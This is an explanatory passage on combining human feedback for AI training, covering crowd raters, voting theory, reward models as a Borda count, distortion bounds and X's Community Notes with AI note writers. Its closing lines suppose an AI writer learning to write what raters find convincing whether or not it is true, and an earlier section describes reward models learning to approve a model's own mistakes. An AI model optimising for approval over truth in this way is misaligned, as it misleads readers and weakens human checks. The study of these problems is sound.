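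People were more useful than models for finding faults in the task itself. Hartmann noticed the problem with "everyone" and "no one" because participants explained their answers, whereas models tended to follow even inconsistent instructions. Organisations should also test models before using them as raters. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026) describes a project that dropped two of its six models because they agreed too little with the rest. Models often share mistakes, so high agreement does not prove quality.

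### Raters who use AI

A rater can also paste the question into a chatbot and submit its answer. If the chatbot is more accurate than the rater, each label may improve while the crowd's combined answer becomes less accurate. Suppose five raters are each right 80% of the time and err independently. Some of them secretly use the same AI model, which is right 90% of the time and gives each of them the same answer.

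| Raters who use the model | Accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|
| None | 94.2% |
| One | 95.7% |
| Two | 94.4% |
| Three or more | 90% |

When a retailer pays five people to judge items by majority vote, it helps if one of them uses an AI model, because the model is a good judge and makes different errors from the other raters. If three of them use the same model, their shared answer decides every vote, and the retailer is paying five people for one model's answer. Hiring more raters won't help as long as most of them use the model.

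The usual quality checks can make this worse. The AI users would score about 90% on gold questions and the honest raters 80%, so a strict pass mark would remove more of the honest ones. A method that estimates reliability from agreement would also favour people who submit the same answers. The problem is most serious when the crowd is judging that same model, because the model would then approve its own mistakes, and a reward model trained on the ratings would learn to approve them too.

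Nakamura and colleagues tried to prevent this by disabling copy and paste and adding several checks for bots and poor-quality answers. These measures make cheating less convenient, but a rater can still retype a question or photograph the screen. AI use is also hard to detect from the labels themselves. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) proposes a way to test whether a model's labels can pass for human ones, including on questions with no single right answer. If recent models agree with careful people as closely as careful people agree with one another, a conscientious rater and an AI user may submit almost identical labels.

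An organisation may do better to run the model itself and count its answer once. The organisation can then look for raters whose answers match the model's unusually often, especially where the model is wrong. Such a match justifies a closer look but doesn't prove cheating, because the same item can mislead both people and models.

### From short labels to long AI outputs

Most of these experiments used headlines, sentences or pictures that a person can judge in seconds. Sheng and colleagues found that relabelling helped most clearly when items were expensive and labels were cheap. Long or expert AI outputs can reverse those conditions, because an AI system can produce another report for almost nothing, but a person may need an hour to read it. Having several people read the same report is then worthwhile only if single judgments are unreliable and the readers are likely to make different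 mistakes.

The finding about effort probably applies here too. The retailer could test this by giving raters different amounts of time to check long chatbot answers with known faults. If those with more time find more faults, longer deadlines and bonuses should help. If they don't, the raters probably lack the knowledge or tools to spot them.

Ho and colleagues' proofreading task could also be a model for better gold questions on long texts. They inserted 20 errors into a real article and counted how many each worker found, which reveals more than a single verdict of "good" or "bad". The retailer could insert false statements about its refund policy into otherwise correct answers. It should base these statements on mistakes that experts have found in real answers, because invented errors may be easier to spot.

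Adding people cannot make up for missing knowledge. Twenty workers per abstract did not match a biomedical expert at sorting abstracts, and judging whether an abstract's claims are true would be much harder. Extra raters also don't help when most of them are wrong, as in one of Wen and colleagues' tests. For outputs this hard to judge, the money is probably better spent on a few people who have proved their skill on similar work than on a large crowd.

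## Combining feedback from people who want different things

Even skilled, careful raters disagree when they want different things. One customer may like a two-line answer while another wants every step explained, and neither is wrong. Other disagreements come from error, as when one rater believes that the retailer never refunds gift cards and another knows that it does. The retailer can often tell error from preference by showing people the relevant facts and asking again. A rater who reads the refund policy will probably change their mind about gift cards, but not about how long an answer should be.

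Methods that weight raters by reliability cannot distinguish raters who make mistakes from raters who want something different. Suppose five customers compare 100 pairs of chatbot answers, one brief and one detailed in each pair. Three customers always choose the brief answer and two always choose the detailed one. Dawid and Skene's method would estimate that the three are always right and the two always wrong. In a plain majority vote, the two could still win a comparison if one of the others joined them, but this method would count their votes as evidence against the answers they want.

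Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) find in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that ordinary preference training assumes there is one true ranking and treats conflicting choices as noisy observations of it. But people often disagree about AI answers. Surge AI, for example, disagreed with about half of the Arena votes it checked.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, measured such disagreement with reward models that estimate a range of scores for each answer. They calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the answers themselves and how much from things the data did not record, such as who the rater was. The answers accounted for 89% of the variation when raters chose the more helpful answer and 77% when they chose the less harmful one, but only 53% when the researchers mixed the two sets of choices. These figures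 come from older models and are not the percentage of raters who agreed, but they show that raters can seem inconsistent simply because they were answering different questions.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Suppose three customers rank three styles of reply from best to worst. The first ranks them brief, friendly, detailed; the second friendly, detailed, brief; and the third detailed, brief, friendly. Two of the three prefer brief to friendly, two prefer friendly to detailed, and two prefer detailed to brief. Each customer's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so no style beats both of the others.

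In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for any rankings that people might have.
- It always produces a collective ranking, possibly with ties but never with a circle.
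- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- No one person's preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.
- The collective order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

The theorem does not apply to a choice between two options, where a majority vote meets every condition. Good methods also exist for more options when preferences follow certain patterns. For example, suppose customers disagree only about length, and each likes an answer less the further it is from their ideal length. Majority voting among an odd number of customers then always gives a ranking, and the winner is the ideal length of the customer in the middle.

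Another way to avoid Arrow's result is to collect more than rankings. Customers could grade each answer as good, acceptable or poor, and the retailer could rank answers by their median grade. This meets versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to grades, but it works well only if customers mean roughly the same thing by "good". The retailer could also add up how much each answer benefits each customer, but it would need a way to compare one person's benefit with another's, and Arrow thought such comparisons made no sense.

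A developer can therefore still combine feedback reasonably, but has to decide which condition to give up. Preference training drops the last one, often without anyone having decided to.

### Preference training as a Borda count

The Borda count gives points for each place in a ranking. With three options, a voter's favourite gets 2 points, the next gets 1 and the last gets 0. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained on pairwise choices ranks answers in the same order as a Borda count would. Their proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the reward model can give each answer any score.

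The result holds because the best-fitting scores predict as many wins for each answer as it actually had. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the answer that wins most often across all its comparisons gets the highest score.

Suppose 55 users rank answer A over B over C, and 45 rank B over C over A.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who prefer it to A | – | 45 | 45 |
| Users who prefer it to B | 55 | – | 0 |
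| Users who prefer it to C | 55 | 100 | – |
| Borda points | 110 | 145 | 45 |

Suppose 55 of 100 users rank three options A, B, C, and the other 45 rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival by 55 to 45, but B wins the Borda count by 145 points to 110 because everyone prefers it to C. A reward model fitted to these choices would predict that 63% of users prefer B to A, when only 45% do. If each option gets a single score, no set of scores can match all three pairwise comparisons exactly.

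B may still be the better choice, because nobody ranks it last and 45 users rank A last. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers, and note the standard criticism that it can reward blandness. But developers may not realise that they have chosen this rule, or that a small change in how they prepare the data can replace it. Many keep only the majority's choice for each pair of answers before training. The reward model then ranks answers by how many of these pairings they win, which is called the Copeland rule, and A comes first.

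The result also depends on which other answers the developer includes. Without C, A would win. A would also overtake B if the developer added eight near-copies of A and users chose evenly among the copies, because B would then be compared with A or one of its copies nine times and with C only once. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, although someone still has to define how similar two answers must be to count as near-copies.

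Users can exploit the rule too. If 36 of A's 55 supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B's total would fall to 109 points and A would win.

Real reward models have to apply what they learn to new answers, so they do not score each answer independently. This can produce results that no sensible voting rule would allow. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a simple kind of reward model can score one answer above another that every rater prefers.

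### Benefits that a vote does not measure

A pairwise choice records which answer a user prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot with mostly high-income users, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Training on their choices leads the chatbot to mention the grant less. Most users benefit slightly, but the students who need the money lose a lot.

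Suppose 20 of 100 students get a benefit of 1 from information about the grant and nothing from a different answer, while the other 80 get 0.1 from the different answer and nothing from the information. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that people choose more consistently when more is at stake. It applies the Bradley–Terry formula to each user, but replaces the difference in scores with the difference in benefit multiplied by a number, β, which measures how closely choices follow benefits.

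If β is 5, the 20 students choose the grant information 99% of the time, and the other 80 choose it 38% of the time, so each answer gets about half the votes. But the grant information has an average benefit of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the other answer. A developer who saw only the even split could easily choose the answer that does 40% as much good.

Gölz and colleagues call the worst such ratio a method's distortion. It compares the highest average benefit that a model could provide with the average benefit of the model that training produces. They proved that if each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

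(β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

The limit is about 2.5 when β is 5 and about 5 when β is 10. Adding more users would not lower it, because the missing information is how strongly each person feels.

Ordinary preference training can do worse, with a distortion of at least about β when β is large. Developers usually keep a trained model close to the original, and under this restriction the distortion can grow exponentially with β. A newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, always achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in a vote.

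Nash learning has a good worst-case guarantee, but it isn't best in every case. With the 55 and 45 users above, it would always choose A, even though B would provide about 32% more benefit on average if each step in a user's ranking were worth the same. The proofs also show how much benefit pairwise choices could lose, but don't measure the loss in real chatbots.

Gölz and colleagues point out that their results also apply to Chatbot Arena's ranking, because the ranking used the same formula that a reward model uses. The top-ranked model could be less useful to the average user than a lower-ranked one.

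Collecting slightly more information from each person can help. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that two comparisons per person can, under certain conditions, reveal how preferences are distributed among users. The time a person takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

### Proposals from voting theory

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should use the theory of collective decisions to choose who gives feedback, what form it takes and how to combine it. A developer could select raters to represent everyone the system affects, the way some governments select citizens' assemblies. On a controversial question, a chatbot could list several answers that together reflect people's views, or vary its answer from one conversation to the next.

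One objection is that diverse feedback may lead to inconsistent behaviour, as when majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Conitzer and colleagues reply that social choice theory also provides tools to understand and prevent such problems. But the theory does not identify a single best rule. In their example, three well-known voting methods produce three different results from the same 23 rankings. A company could try several rules and keep the one whose result it liked, so it should commit to a rule before it sees the votes.

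Giving more weight to strong preferences also has risks. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Users who know that intensity counts also have a reason to exaggerate. The researchers instead scored each answer by the low end of its estimated range, which penalises answers that some raters would strongly reject. In a test with prompts designed to elicit harm, this roughly halved how often the reward model preferred the harmful answer.

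A chatbot can also avoid some of the conflict by giving different people different answers. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed a method that does this for groups defined in advance, even if some people belong to several. They tested it on human ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and measuring the benefit with separate ratings. For the group that did worst, the average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, which picked everyone's coffee from the same mix.

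The improvement is substantial, but choosing coffee is much simpler than judging a chatbot. The method also requires knowing which groups a user belongs to. It can help the retailer give each customer answers of the length they like, but it cannot help with decisions that must be the same for everyone, such as the refund policy.

### When majorities contradict one another

Combining judgments can also go wrong when the questions are linked. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives the example of a court that must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

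| | Valid contract? | Contract broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge on a court can be consistent even when the majority accepts both reasons for liability but rejects the conclusion. List and Pettit proved that no voting rule that treats all people alike and all questions alike can produce a complete, consistent set of answers for every possible combination of views.

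The same could happen to a panel of clerks or AI judges that votes separately on whether a receipt is genuine, whether a claim is in time, and whether to pay the refund. A customer might then learn that the receipt was genuine and the claim was in time, but the retailer had refused the refund anyway. An auditor would not know whether to correct the reasons or the verdict.

The retailer could have the panel vote only on the conditions for a refund and derive the verdict from those votes, or vote only on the verdict. Suppose a refund is due only if two conditions both hold, and three clerks each judge each condition independently, with 80% accuracy.

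| Claim | Right result if clerks vote on the reasons | Right result if clerks vote on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Meets both conditions | 80% | 70% |
| Fails one condition | 91% | 93% |
| Fails both conditions | 98.9% | 99.5% |

Voting on the reasons is much better at approving valid claims and slightly worse at refusing invalid ones. It also gives the customer an explanation that supports the decision. But the retailer must decide in advance which questions count as reasons, and List and Pettit note that people often disagree about this.

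Requiring a larger majority can prevent contradictions but may leave questions undecided. With three questions, each decision needs more than two thirds of the votes to rule out contradictions, so a panel of three must be unanimous. The court in the example would then decide none of its questions. Another option is to let one person settle contradictory results, which gives that person more power than the rest of the panel.

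### Community Notes

The social network X has a system called Community Notes, which lets users write short notes on posts that may be misleading and rate one another's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A program converts these ratings to 1, 0.5 and 0. It publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, an approach known as bridging.

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the formula for the rating that the program expects each person to give each note:

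expected rating = general mood + rater's friendliness + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The general mood is the same for every rating, and a rater's friendliness is their tendency to call any note helpful. The program estimates all the terms from the ratings alone, without asking anyone about their politics. Raters who tend to like the same notes get similar viewpoints. The last term raises the expected rating if a rater and a note are on the same side and lowers it if they are on opposite sides.

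Only the note's helpfulness score counts towards publication. *Birdwatch* (2022) describes the original version of the program, which labels a note helpful if this score is at least 0.40 and not helpful if it is −0.08 or less. Notes in between need more ratings.

Suppose 80% of raters have a viewpoint of +1 and the rest have a viewpoint of −1. Suppose also that general mood and friendliness together add 0.2 to every rating.

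| | Divisive note | Bridging note |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from the larger side | 1 | 0.75 |
| Average rating from the smaller side | 0 | 0.75 |
| Average of all ratings | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.50 | 0 |
| Note's helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.55 |

A plain average would favour the divisive note, but the program would publish only the bridging note because it attributes the divisive note's popularity mostly to its supporters' shared viewpoint. Unlike a method that weights raters by reliability, the program does not treat the smaller side as less accurate for disagreeing.

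This example leaves out a penalty that the program places on large estimates. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, the penalty is five times as heavy for helpfulness as for viewpoint, so a note gets a high estimate for general helpfulness only when the evidence is strong. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that the penalty has the same effect as adding about nine ratings of zero helpfulness to each new note. A note whose helpfulness would eventually settle at 0.50 would therefore need about 36 ratings to reach 0.40.

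The penalty protects against publishing a note because of a few lucky or coordinated votes, but it also delays good notes. *Needs More Ratings* examined 529,847 unpublished notes that met all the main requirements except the 0.40 threshold. Of these, 33.7% needed only more ratings of the same quality. The rest would have stayed unpublished no matter how many such ratings they received.

Outsiders can check how X turns ratings into decisions about which notes to show, because X publishes the program and the data. When *Request a Note* (2025) ran the program again, 99.7% of the results matched X's. This shows that the decisions are reproducible, but it doesn't show that the notes are true. A note with a false claim can be shown if both sides believe it, and a correct note can stay hidden if one side dislikes it.

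*Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that X also represents each viewpoint with a single number, to avoid reading too much into limited data. One number may describe a left–right divide well, but it cannot fully represent people who agree about politics but disagree about, say, medicine.

Bridging works better for a note that everyone will see than for an answer that only a minority needs. If the college-admissions chatbot used bridging, high-income students could keep the grant information from getting a high score simply because they didn't need it.

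### AI systems that write the notes

Since 2025, X has let users build AI systems that propose notes on posts, while human raters still decide which notes to publish. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) tested one such system between November 2025 and January 2026, comparing its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. Raters across the political spectrum rated the AI notes more favourably. The researchers caution that AI and human notes arrive at systematically different times, which makes it hard to compare how many of each kind X published.

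*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), which presents X's tools for AI writers, reports that AI notes improved speed, made better use of ratings and increased the yield of published notes. The tools' developers made this assessment themselves, but the favourable ratings in the independent test are consistent with it.

AI writing may also make the notes more alike. The news site Indicator reported that eight AI bots were writing half of all Community Notes. If those bots rely on similar models or sources, they may repeat one another's mistakes across many posts. Human raters could reject those notes, but only if enough of them know that the notes are wrong. An AI writer trained on past ratings could make mistakes harder to catch by learning to write what both sides find convincing, whether or not it is true.
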